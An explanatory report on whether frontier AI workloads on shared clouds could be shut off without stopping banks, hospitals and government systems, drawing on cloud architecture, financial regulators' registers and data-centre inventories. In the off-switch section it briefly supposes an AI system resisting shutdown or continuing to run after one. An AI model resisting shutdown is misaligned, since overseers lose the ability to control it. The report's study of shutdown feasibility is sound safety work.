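# Frontier AI compute and essential services on shared cloud infrastructure: can AI be shut off alone?

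## How clouds host AI and essential services

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. A hyperscaler is a company that rents out servers, storage, databases and networks from very large data centres around the world, along with ready-made services such as login checks. Customers run their own software on top. The three biggest hyperscalers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft with its Azure cloud, and Google Cloud. The analyst firm Synergy Research Group estimated that enterprises spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, with 26% going to AWS, 19% to Microsoft and 16% to Google (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

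Cloud customers include essential services (those whose loss quickly harms the public), mainly banking and payments, health care, logistics and government. Cloud providers also rent out frontier AI compute, the specialised chips and supporting servers and networks used to train or run the most capable AI models. That side of the business is growing faster. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, put the growth of cloud services specific to generative AI at 165% a year in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026).

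The company that runs an AI model may also run a bank's payments, sometimes in the same building. If somebody had to stop the AI in an emergency, could they stop only the AI (a selective shut-off), or would the payments stop too?

### When an off-switch works

People often respond to worries about dangerous AI by saying that a computer can always be switched off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that this is often right, because an operator can disconnect a model on known machines, revoke its permissions or power down its hardware. But this response depends on three assumptions.

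1. Somebody notices the danger in time.
2. The danger lies in components that people can reach.
3. Stopping it does not create an even greater hazard.

The first condition can fail because testing misses behaviour that appears only in real use. The second can fail because copies of a system run in several data centres, or because people and other software have already acted on its outputs, so stopping one component leaves the wider process going. An AI system might also resist a shut-off or keep running after it. The third condition can fail even when the switch works. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system and still hesitate because it has no workable alternative to what the system does. They name independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures as ways to make a shut-off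 less disruptive.

This argument is conceptual and isn't based on measurements. Sienicki and Sienicki list six factors that affect the capacity to intervene, including the ability to isolate components, the dependence of important functions and the availability of independent fallbacks, but they give no formula for combining them. Whether the third condition holds on a real cloud is an empirical question.

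Dependence can take two forms. One hospital may use an AI model to sort its referrals, while another may use no AI but share a power feed or login system with the model. Sienicki and Sienicki focus mostly on the first kind of dependence, but shared clouds add the second. Shutting off only the AI would still hurt the first hospital but not the second.

### Regions and availability zones

Hyperscalers divide their data centres so that one accident does not take down everything. A region is a group of data centres in one area. An availability zone is one or more of those buildings, with its own power and network, designed to fail independently. AWS puts at least three zones in every region, up to about 100 km apart, according to its white paper on fault isolation (AWS, 2024). The zones share no generators or cooling equipment, and AWS designs them to draw on independent substations. Microsoft's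 *What are availability zones?* describes much the same layout for Azure, though some Azure regions have no zones.

The design allows for the sudden loss of a building. Microsoft's sales material promises that a customer's data will survive "if someone cuts the power". To keep a service running as well, the customer needs spare machines elsewhere. AWS gives the example of an application that needs six servers and is spread across three zones. To survive the loss of one zone without starting new machines, the customer must keep three servers running in each zone, and so pay for nine, 50% more than it normally uses. If a zone fails, a bank that has done this may see little disruption, while a customer in the same building without spare machines elsewhere loses service.

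Zones separate locations within a region to contain fires, floods and power cuts, and neither company defines a zone by what runs in it. A region is shared if both accelerators and ordinary business servers run there. Customers may not know which building their workloads are in, because Azure numbers zones differently for different subscriptions, so one customer's zone 1 can be another's zone 2. Azure also chooses the zone for some resources.

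### Control plane and data plane

Cloud software is also divided into a control plane, which creates, changes and authorises cloud resources, and a data plane, which is the running service that customers use. For example, the control plane starts a rented server, which then runs as part of the data plane. AWS designs the data plane to continue with its last instructions if the control plane breaks, a property it calls static stability. The American bank Capital One relies on this. Its *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* explains that the control plane for rented servers can fail or go offline without affecting any server already running.

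Turning off the control plane would leave the bank running, but it would leave the AI model running too. Deleting a server is itself a control-plane action, so an operator can remove one AI workload with ordinary commands only if the control plane is working. The alternative is a less precise method, such as cutting the power.

Some control planes serve many regions. AWS keeps the control plane for its identity service, Identity and Access Management (IAM), in a single region in northern Virginia. The control plane for its domain name service, which turns web addresses into machine addresses, is there too. Copies of the data planes run in every region, designed so that customers elsewhere could still log in and look up addresses if Virginia went down, though a real outage may not go as designed. Those customers might not be able to change permissions or create any resource that needs a new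 address. Azure's identity and domain name services are also global, according to Microsoft's *Describe Azure physical infrastructure*.

AWS has one harder boundary, called a partition. Its Chinese regions and its US government regions each form a partition with a separate identity system. But AWS publishes instructions for connecting applications in the government partition to AI models in its commercial regions. A government office that follows them depends on AI in the commercial cloud, even though its own servers are isolated from that cloud.

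### Accelerators, training and inference

Most business software runs on general-purpose processors, while AI runs mainly on accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Accelerators are used for both training and inference. Training produces a model, typically with thousands of accelerators working on one task for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, which AWS's *Making inference requests* describes as generating an output from an input. Interrupting a training run delays a future product, and developers save their progress along the way, whereas interrupting inference takes away something people are using at that moment. The third condition therefore mostly concerns inference.

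Accelerators also need far more electricity in a given space. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. By 2027 a single advanced rack, a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Ordinary racks draw much less power. The Uptime Institute (2026), which surveys data-centre operators, finds that typical densities are only now moving toward 10 kilowatts per rack.

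That difference gives operators a reason to keep the two apart, even on one site. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), 52% of respondents said their facility had built or upgraded hall space dedicated to high-density equipment in the past year. A separate hall may be easier to switch off separately if it also has its own power feed and cooling. But high-density halls do not always run AI. Respondents cited enterprise software more often than any other application as the reason for such halls (59%), so switching one off could also shut down business systems. A dedicated AI campus, built mainly or wholly for accelerators, provides the clearest separation.

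### A payment and a chatbot request

Monzo, a British digital bank with 15 million customers, runs more than 3,000 software services on AWS, according to AWS's *Boosting resilience using a multicloud strategy with Monzo*. By Monzo's account, when a customer taps a card in a shop, Mastercard's request first reaches the bank's own data centres, which hold the equipment that connects to the payment networks. It then goes to small "edge services" in the cloud, which only pass it on to the payment-processing software. That software makes a series of small decisions, such as whether the card is frozen, then updates the balance and sends an answer back to Mastercard. The software relies on a database on AWS that, according to AWS, handles over 2 million reads a second at peak.

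A general payment-system blueprint from AWS (2022) covers the parts that Monzo's description leaves out. A request from the internet passes through a firewall, a gateway and a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers. IAM controls which software may do what, and another service manages the encryption keys. The blueprint keeps the core banking system inside the bank.

Now suppose the shop has a chatbot on its website, which uses a model from Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out AI models. The shop's software sends the customer's question to Bedrock's address in one region. AWS authenticates the sender, then separately checks its permissions through IAM, according to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. The question then reaches a copy of the model on AWS's own network. Each model developer's models sit in a separate AWS account that the developer cannot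 enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Accelerators generate the reply piece by piece, and the shop's software displays it.

AWS's *How inference works in Amazon Bedrock* describes a setting that lets AWS automatically route model requests to other regions. The broadest version can use any of AWS's commercial regions. Switching off the accelerators in one region might therefore only move the model's work to another.

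| | Bank payment | Chatbot request | Where the paths may meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | IAM and encryption keys | IAM | The same identity service |
| Network | Private line or internet, firewall, load balancer | Bedrock's regional address, then AWS's internal network | Address lookup and the region's network |
| Servers | General-purpose servers | General-purpose servers to handle the request, accelerators to answer it | The general-purpose servers |
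| Storage | Account database | Model files, sometimes saved conversations | Underlying storage systems |
| Power | The building's supply | The building's supply, with far more per rack | The same supply, if they share a building |

Only the identity row is confirmed, because AWS's documents name IAM on both paths. The other rows are possibilities that depend on where AWS has put each workload. A selective shut-off can still work when a component is shared, provided it doesn't disable the component itself. For example, withdrawing one customer's permission to call a model uses IAM but doesn't affect IAM's other users.

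Monzo has also prepared for losing AWS altogether. Its backup, Monzo Stand-in, runs on another company's cloud with separately written code, and can connect straight to the bank's own data centres. It has only 18 services, enough to make payments, send and receive transfers and show balances, and adds only about 1% to running costs. This is close to the independent fallback that Sienicki and Sienicki have in mind, but it is one bank's arrangement and covers a small part of what the bank normally does.

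### Six levels of shut-off

The unit that someone switches off determines how much else stops along with the AI. These units fall into six levels, from narrowest to widest.

1. Model: one AI model stops for all its users. Its developer can act on the copies it runs itself, and the cloud provider on the copies it hosts.
2. Customer account: one customer loses a model, all AI services or everything it rents. The provider can act, and so can the customer.
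3. Accelerator cluster: a linked group of AI chips stops, with every job on it. The provider can act, or a customer that rents the whole cluster.
4. Building: everything under one roof stops. The data-centre operator can act, and so can its electricity supplier.
5. Region: every zone in one area stops. The provider can act, on its own decision or on the order of a government with authority over the sites.
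6. Whole provider: all the company's services stop worldwide. Only its own leadership can act everywhere at once.

The two narrowest levels of shutoff are already routine. AWS may suspend a customer's access to any one model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks the rules or ignores its questions, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. It can also block a single model for a single account, and the customer cannot undo this in its own settings, according to AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InvokeModel API errors in Amazon Bedrock?* Neither step has to affect a service such as a bank's database. But both block access while leaving the chips running, and they work only if the provider knows which model or account to block and can trust its own software to block it.

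Cutting power to a building requires much less knowledge than blocking a model, but it also stops everything else inside. How much else stops depends on the type of site. At a dedicated AI campus, cutting a building's power may be nearly as selective as blocking a model, but in a shared region it could take down a hospital's records along with a chatbot.

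## Surveys and registers of dependence on clouds and AI models

Financial regulators publish lists of important technology suppliers, central banks survey firms about their use of AI, and members of parliament quote figures on government systems. These sources mostly name companies and rarely buildings, so they are less precise than the list of tenants someone would want before cutting power to a shared building. For the same reason, their evidence on hosting bears mainly on the widest shut-off level, the whole provider. The surveys of AI use bear on the narrowest level, the individual model, because they indicate who would lose something if one model stopped while every other server kept running.

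### Europe's list of critical suppliers

Banks, insurers and investment firms in the European Union keep registers of their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT). Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, the three European authorities for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets use these registers to identify suppliers whose failure could harm the financial system. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the method. The authorities first collected the registers. They then assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system as a whole, its role in supporting "critical or important functions", and how easily customers could replace it. Suppliers that looked critical could object before the final decision.

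ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs*, published on 18 November 2025, has 19 names. It includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, along with telecoms companies, IT consultancies and sellers of financial data such as Bloomberg. It also includes Equinix and InterXion, which rent out space in data centres where customers install their own machines. A bank that avoids the hyperscalers could therefore still lose the use of its machines if someone cut the power to a building it shares with other tenants.

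The list is alphabetical and contains no numbers, so it doesn't show how many banks use AWS, what they use it for or where the servers are. Replaceability is the criterion most relevant to what would stop working, but it concerns finding another supplier, which may take a bank many months. A bank with spare servers running elsewhere might keep operating after the loss of a building and still have no practical way of leaving AWS. A place on the list is therefore good evidence that losing the whole provider would cause lasting trouble in finance, but weak evidence about the effects of losing one building.

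DORA also produces data on failures. Walker (2026) reports in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that third parties caused a third of ICT failures in the regime's first annual report. Third parties include software vendors and telecoms networks as well as clouds, so clouds caused at most a third of the failures. The proportion also doesn't show how much harm each failure did.

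No specialist AI developer is on the European list, so Anthropic and OpenAI are both outside the regime for now. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said such developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime, but the officials gave no timetable. Banks may already depend on these developers' models through a contract with another company, such as AWS when they use a model through Amazon Bedrock. The article points out that financial firms have to consider this indirect dependence too.

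### Britain's critical third parties

Britain has a similar regime. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if disruption at the supplier could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The first four designations, of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). Five of the nine companies are also on the European list, including the three biggest hyperscalers.

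Designation lets the Bank of England and two other financial regulators gather information from a supplier, assess its resilience and make rules for it. The supplier must manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident. The Financial Conduct Authority's announcement, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), adds that banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans. The regulators oversee only the services a supplier provides to finance, not its hosting of hospitals or ministries or any AI work it does for customers in other sectors.

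The Treasury names legal entities, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, not services or sites. The nine entities are also not separate points of failure. Form3, which processes payments, runs on several cloud providers at once, as Wraight notes, so a bank that relies on Form3 also relies indirectly on those clouds. Form3's design should let it survive the loss of one of them. A regulator working out what would stop if a given cloud shut down would have to trace each of these chains of dependence.

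Stanciuc (2026), in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*, says the Treasury found that over 65% of UK organisations depend for infrastructure on the four cloud companies designated in July, but the Treasury's press release does not contain that figure. The article also applies it to "UK organisations" in one place and "British firms" in another, and financial firms are only a small part of either group. Even if the figure is right, it combines four companies, so it does not give the share of organisations that would suffer if any one of them stopped, or how many of those could carry on without it.

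### Central government

In a House of Commons debate on 16 June 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins said that about 55% of British central government organisations report having over 60% of their estate in the cloud. She said the vast majority of that was with two American providers. She gave no source, date or sample size for these figures, and did not define "estate", which could mean servers, applications or spending.

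Her figure is also consistent with the average organisation having anywhere from 33% to 82% of its systems in the cloud. The average would be 33% if 55% of organisations had just over 60% of their systems there and the rest had none. It would be 82% if 55% had everything there and the rest had exactly 60%. Organisations also differ greatly in size, so neither average would give the share of all government computing that is in the cloud.

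In the same debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, said that AWS and Microsoft together have 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, citing Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. She stressed that this was an estimate. By Synergy's estimates, the two companies together have 45% of enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure. The two figures may cover different territories, periods and kinds of service. Onwurah's figure also covers the whole market, so it is limited evidence about government, whose choices may differ from those of other customers.

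Onwurah's more important point was that the government also does not know how far it depends on AWS and Microsoft. She had put written questions to ministers about this over seven years, and reported that nobody tracks it across departments. She asked the minister how he would assess a threat that the government was not measuring, and proposed a clause that would require a review of the risks arising from the number of cloud providers. Another MP proposed limiting how many customers in one sector a technology-management company could serve, and cited the dependence on AWS and Microsoft as an example of the danger. Any such limit would require a count of customers by sector, which for government is close to the record Onwurah could not obtain.

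Onwurah also said that Crown Hosting, a sovereign hosting service for the public sector, runs only 4% of the government's legacy services. Legacy services are older systems, so many of the other 96% may still run on departments' own machines rather than on the hyperscalers' clouds. A cloud shut-off would not directly affect those services.

The UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. In Hansard's *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations* (2025), a minister explained that this put their loss on the same footing as the loss of energy or water supplies. The minister described the designation as covering data centres in general, so it includes both those that house AI accelerators and those that hold tax records. In the same debate, Lord Jamieson complained that a common definition of a data centre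 was broad enough to include almost anything with a computer in it. The designation shows that the state regards the loss of data centres as serious, but it does not help determine which of them could be shut down without harming public services.

Geography may make this harder. Alex Sobel, another MP in the June debate, said that most of the UK's data centres are in Greater London. If so, a cut across that area could affect government systems, banks and AI models together, even if they were in different buildings.

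### Health records and logistics

Neither financial regime covers hospitals. Oracle, which is on both the European and the British lists, sells hospital record systems as well as cloud hosting. British financial regulators can ask Oracle how it would keep a bank's services running, but their powers do not extend to its hospital customers.

In the June debate, Onwurah named the National Health Service (NHS) and the tax authority among the public bodies with multi-year agreements that tie them more closely to the big cloud providers. Collins objected to the NHS's growing reliance on Palantir, an American software company that won the contract for an NHS data platform in 2023. Both points concern contracts, which are not enough to establish where patient records are stored, because a software company may use another company's servers. Hospitals can run the record system made by Epic, Oracle's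 main American rival, in their own data centres or on someone else's servers, so a cut at AWS or Azure might affect some hospitals that use Epic and not others. An investigator would have to ask each hospital where its live system runs, where the backup runs, and whether staff can see essential information such as allergies and medication if both are unavailable.

Logistics presents a similar problem, and governments also disagree about which parts of it are essential. The British bill left out food supply and large retailers when MPs debated it in June. The MP who chairs the joint parliamentary committee on national security said a minister had described essential services as those whose computer failures pose an "imminent threat to life". The MP argued that a collapse of food supplies would meet that test, and noted that the EU's equivalent law already covers food distribution.

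Onwurah's example was Marks & Spencer, a British retailer of food and clothing. After a cyber-attack in 2025, its customers could not order online for months, and its half-year profit fell from £390 million to £3 million. The episode shows that a distributor's computer systems can take months to restore, but it is not evidence about hosting, because the cause was an attack rather than a cloud shut-off. A brief, planned interruption might do far less damage, particularly if the company's data remained intact and it only had to restart its servers.

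### How far banks depend on AI models

Banks also depend on AI models, and the best evidence of this comes from surveys of regulated firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The fourth survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the survey was published on 26 October and found 86% of firms adopting AI.

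Firms in the survey also reported third-party AI in 53% of the systems they rate as most important, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and their answers are self-reported.

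For a rough comparison with earlier survey rounds, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives adoption figures for 2022 and 2024, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) summarises the 2024 findings on suppliers.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI from third parties | – | A third of all AI uses | 53% of the most important AI systems |
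| Share of the top three cloud suppliers | – | 73% of reported cloud providers | 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships |

Only the first row compares figures that measure nearly the same thing. In the second row, the 33% covers all uses and the 53% covers only the most important ones, so the figures do not show that reliance on outside AI rose. Firms may always have relied on outside suppliers more for their important systems than for their minor ones.

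The number of relationships is also a poor measure of how much work each supplier does. Suppose every bank has one contract with each of three large clouds and one with a fourth supplier. The large clouds then have 75% of the relationships, whether the fourth supplier does 1% of the computing or 90%. The survey figures are good evidence that the same few clouds appear in many banks' AI arrangements, but they are a poor guide to how much would stop if one of those clouds went down.

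In the 2024 round, the top three suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported but only 44% of the model providers. If that pattern still holds, withdrawing one developer's models would affect fewer banks than switching off one large cloud. The pattern may have changed in the two years since, because many of the models in use in 2024 are now obsolete.

Surveys of "AI" also cover much more than frontier AI. The Bank's surveys include all kinds of machine learning, even small statistical models that flag unusual payments and may run on an ordinary processor. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up only 17% of AI uses in 2024. The share has probably risen since. According to 凤凰网, 80% of firms in the 2026 survey had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. But an order to stop only the most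 capable models would not affect many of the AI systems in these surveys.

Elsewhere the evidence is thinner. A European Central Bank paper published in November 2026 says that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The paper draws on several surveys but warns that their results are not directly comparable, because they asked different groups different questions. It cites a finding by the EU's statistics office that about 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year. That figure covers businesses in general and does not separate out hospitals or carriers. It could also count a firm that uses AI once a month to draft letters the same as one that could not operate without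 it.

### Which uses of AI have a fallback

Adoption figures don't show what a bank would do if its AI model became unavailable. That depends on how quickly the bank needs answers, how many it needs, and whether it has kept another way to get them.

To check a card payment for fraud, for example, a bank's payment software may send details of the purchase to an AI model and wait for a risk score. If the model is unavailable, the software can let the payment through unchecked, which engineers call failing open, or refuse it, which they call failing closed. Failing open exposes the bank to fraud. If the software fails closed, the customer can't pay, and the public would experience the loss of an AI model as the loss of a payment system, even though all the bank's servers were still working.

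A better-prepared bank would have fixed rules ready, such as refusing large purchases from new shops, because staff could not check each purchase by hand in the few seconds available. Other uses of AI leave more time. The table applies the same reasoning to the uses that the European Central Bank paper identifies. Its last column lists arrangements that a bank could make, not ones that regulators have found in place.

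| Use of AI | When the bank needs an answer | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud check during a payment | Within seconds | Fixed rules or lower spending limits, with no time for a person to decide |
| Search for suspicious activity after payments | Hours or days | Staff who check a smaller number of cases |
| Credit scoring | Minutes for an instant loan, days for a mortgage | An older scoring formula, or a loan officer |
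| Research for portfolio management | Usually hours or days | Human analysts |

Survey results on autonomy partly indicate how often people are still involved. According to 凤凰网, only 2% of firms in the 2026 survey gave their AI agents high autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. The sample was about 100, so 2% is roughly two firms. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid AI to make trading decisions by itself. These results suggest that a sudden loss of frontier models would not stop most trading.

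However, human approval is a limited safeguard, because an employee who approves 500 AI-written assessments a day could not necessarily write that many. Automation also appears to have already been common outside trading. Lewis Silkin reports that 55% of AI uses in the earlier 2024 survey involved some automated decision-making.

Trends in AI use matter too, because a fallback that relies on people needs people who still know how to do the work. The European Central Bank paper cites Anthropic's data on the use of its Claude.ai chatbot. The share of task-oriented interactions in which users handed over a task instead of working on it with the AI rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August. The data cover a general chatbot and are more than a year old, so they are only a loose guide to banks. If banks have moved the same way, though, they will find it harder to keep the human expertise that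 Sienicki and Sienicki recommend retaining.

Some firms may not know which models they depend on. Only 24% of firms in the 2026 survey said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on safety assurances from the supplier, 凤凰网 reports. Suppose a bank buys fraud-detection software from a specialist company, which sends some of its cases to a frontier model. The bank's staff may regard the software as an ordinary purchase and learn about the model only when it stops working. A second supplier does not protect the bank if its software uses the same model, or a different model on the same cloud. The European Central Bank paper warns that the same technology can expose institutions across the sector to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

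Because of these dependencies, a narrower shutdown may not do less harm. Blocking a model for everyone leaves a bank's account database and login system running, but it disrupts every bank whose fraud checks call that model, in any region or country. Cutting power to one building might harm fewer banks if the model's provider can answer their requests from another site, but then the AI would also keep running.

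### AI inside the cloud's own operations

Cloud providers can also use AI to run the cloud itself, for example to spot failing equipment, sort alarms or write the changes that engineers make to the control plane. If somebody shut off a model used for this work, customers' servers would not stop at once, because the data plane can continue with its last instructions. The risk of an outage would grow over hours or days, as faults accumulated and engineers had to find and repair them without their usual tools. Losing the model could therefore harm even a bank that uses no AI itself.

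The size of this risk depends on whether engineers can still do the work themselves and whether the provider's tools call the same models that an emergency order would stop. The European and British announcements on critical suppliers contain no figures on either point. DORA lets EU regulators request information from designated providers and inspect them, as Business Quarter explains, and British regulators can gather information about the resilience of the services banks rely on. Regulators could usefully ask AWS, Microsoft and Google which of their repair and recovery procedures require an AI model, where that model runs, and when their engineers last completed those procedures without it.

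## Records of where frontier AI runs

Regulators' lists give only company names. Researchers who count AI chips can often tell from satellite images, permits and company filings which buildings hold the accelerators and roughly how much power those buildings use, because a building that draws as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. They rarely know who else uses the buildings. Anyone who wanted to cut the power to a building or a region would need to know both where the accelerators are and who else uses the same sites.

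### How Epoch AI measures a data centre

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, keeps the main public inventory of AI data centres. In late November 2026 the inventory covered 99, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electricity available to servers, storage and network equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, almost twice New York City's peak demand.

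Epoch AI's researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, according to its *Methodology*. From above, a modern AI data centre can be distinguished from a warehouse by its rows of cooling units and backup generators and a nearby substation. When the researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and recognised the buildings because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana.

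The cooling units also give away the size of the load. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so a building's servers cannot draw much more power than its cooling can remove. From the specifications of hundreds of products, the researchers built a statistical model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans. They then calculate:

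IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. In these estimates, the whole facility's peak demand is usually IT power multiplied by 1.2 for a hyperscaler and 1.4 for any other operator. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling for the building, and the water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure.

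Permits also show how much backup power a site has, because a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit that lists its backup diesel generators. Operators often install enough to power the whole site, but at the largest AI sites, backup capacity is increasingly well below peak demand. A building that can't keep all its servers running through a power cut would suit a bank or hospital poorly, so limited backup is indirect evidence that a site is for AI alone.

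These estimates have wide margins of error. A cooling unit's real capacity could in theory be half or double what the model predicts, but where the researchers had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of it. They estimate that 80% of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At one site in Texas, six separate methods gave between 139 and 190 MW per building. The model can be badly wrong if someone misidentifies the equipment. It once gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

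For a shut-off, a 40% error in a known building's power matters less than an error about what the power is used for. Epoch AI infers the chip type from what the owner had recently acquired, unless the company has disclosed it, then divides the building's IT power by the power needed for each chip and its supporting equipment. The formula allows only about 12% of the IT power for anything other than AI servers. But a cooling tower removes heat from a bank's database servers as well as from GPUs, so if a building held both and no one had disclosed it, the formula would count the bank's electricity as power for AI chips.

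The inventory also covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity by its researchers' estimate, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Outsiders cannot fully repeat the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method does not explain in detail how to read the images. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis has a rival model but sells it privately.

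### The largest sites

The table gives Epoch AI's latest estimates for four of the five largest sites and one smaller Google campus. Quotation marks show where the inventory lists a user as uncertain.

| Site | IT power | Owner of the chips | Listed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Project Rainier) | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
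| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft ("likely") |
| Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW | Google | Google DeepMind ("speculative") |

The last column lists only AI labs, because Epoch AI defines a user as an AI lab that uses the site's computing and its database has no field for other tenants. "OpenAI" in that column therefore means that OpenAI is the only AI developer the researchers know of at the site. The column would not show a bank, hospital or government office that also used it. The companies' statements about each site are better evidence of whether these sites are separate.

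The clearest statement is about **Abilene**. Clay Magouyrk, an Oracle executive, told investors on 10 September 2026 that six of the site's eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been delivered to "the customer", in the singular. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* adds the last two buildings from November, but it extrapolates that date from how long the earlier ones took. The same kind of reasoning had already produced too high a figure for the site, which Epoch AI's *Changelog* cut in April after Oracle disclosed that only 200 MW was running.

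Several companies could stop the AI at Abilene. OpenAI can halt its own jobs, Oracle can turn off its chips, and whoever runs the buildings, which the developer Crusoe built, can cut their power. If OpenAI is the only tenant, even cutting power to every building would shut off only AI.

Amazon similarly built **New Carlisle** with Anthropic in mind as the single customer, according to a press report summarised in OODA Loop's *At Amazon's Biggest Data Center, Everything Is Supersized for A.I*. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the site now has 18 working buildings full of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators. An air permit filed in May 2026 covers 14 more buildings, which could bring the site to 1,925 MW in early 2028. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) found from its own satellite analysis that the site passed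 1 GW in March 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for that month was 910 MW of IT power, or about 1.1 GW with cooling, so the two agree if Cleanview counted the whole facility.

**Colossus 2** belongs to SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI. The site runs only AI, as far as has been reported, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three companies that use it, including Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cutting the site's power to stop one company's model would also disrupt the other two. A cut by the local utility might not be enough to shut the site down, because it first ran on gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi. It began drawing power from the public grid only recently, according to The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026). If the turbines are still available, someone would have to stop those too.

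**Fairwater** is Microsoft's name for a network of AI sites. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings Atlanta-based AI ‘super factory’ online* (2025) describes them as a new class of site, distinct from the company's ordinary data centres but linked to them. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists only OpenAI and Microsoft as users of the Atlanta site, both as "likely", but Herrera (2025) reported for the Wall Street Journal that the French developer Mistral and xAI would also use it. An inventory that can miss an AI developer could also miss a business that has nothing to do with AI. Microsoft is a tenant on the Atlanta campus, which the data-centre company QTS built. Two more buildings are under construction there, and their tenant is unknown. A sister site in Wisconsin has 369 MW and could reach 2,263 MW in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

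Google's sites are the hardest to classify. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the campus holds several generations of TPUs, and names Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, only as a speculative user. Epoch AI estimates that a larger Google site at Pryor, Oklahoma, has the computing power of about 637,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Google uses TPUs for its own products and also rents them to other companies. A TPU campus could therefore run a DeepMind training job, a Google search feature and a cloud customer's fraud-detection model at the same time, and overhead images could not distinguish them.

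### How much stands apart

Company statements and press reports give good reason to treat six sites as dedicated AI campuses: the two Fairwater sites, Abilene, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and its older neighbour Colossus 1. Colossus 1 has 340 MW, and SpaceX has contracted all of its capacity to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Together the six sites have about 4.5 GW of IT power, or 28% of the inventory. If the inventory covers 46% of the world's AI computing, they have roughly 13% of the world total. Uncertainty about coverage alone widens that estimate to between 9% and 22%, and the calculation also uses power as a rough proxy for computing.

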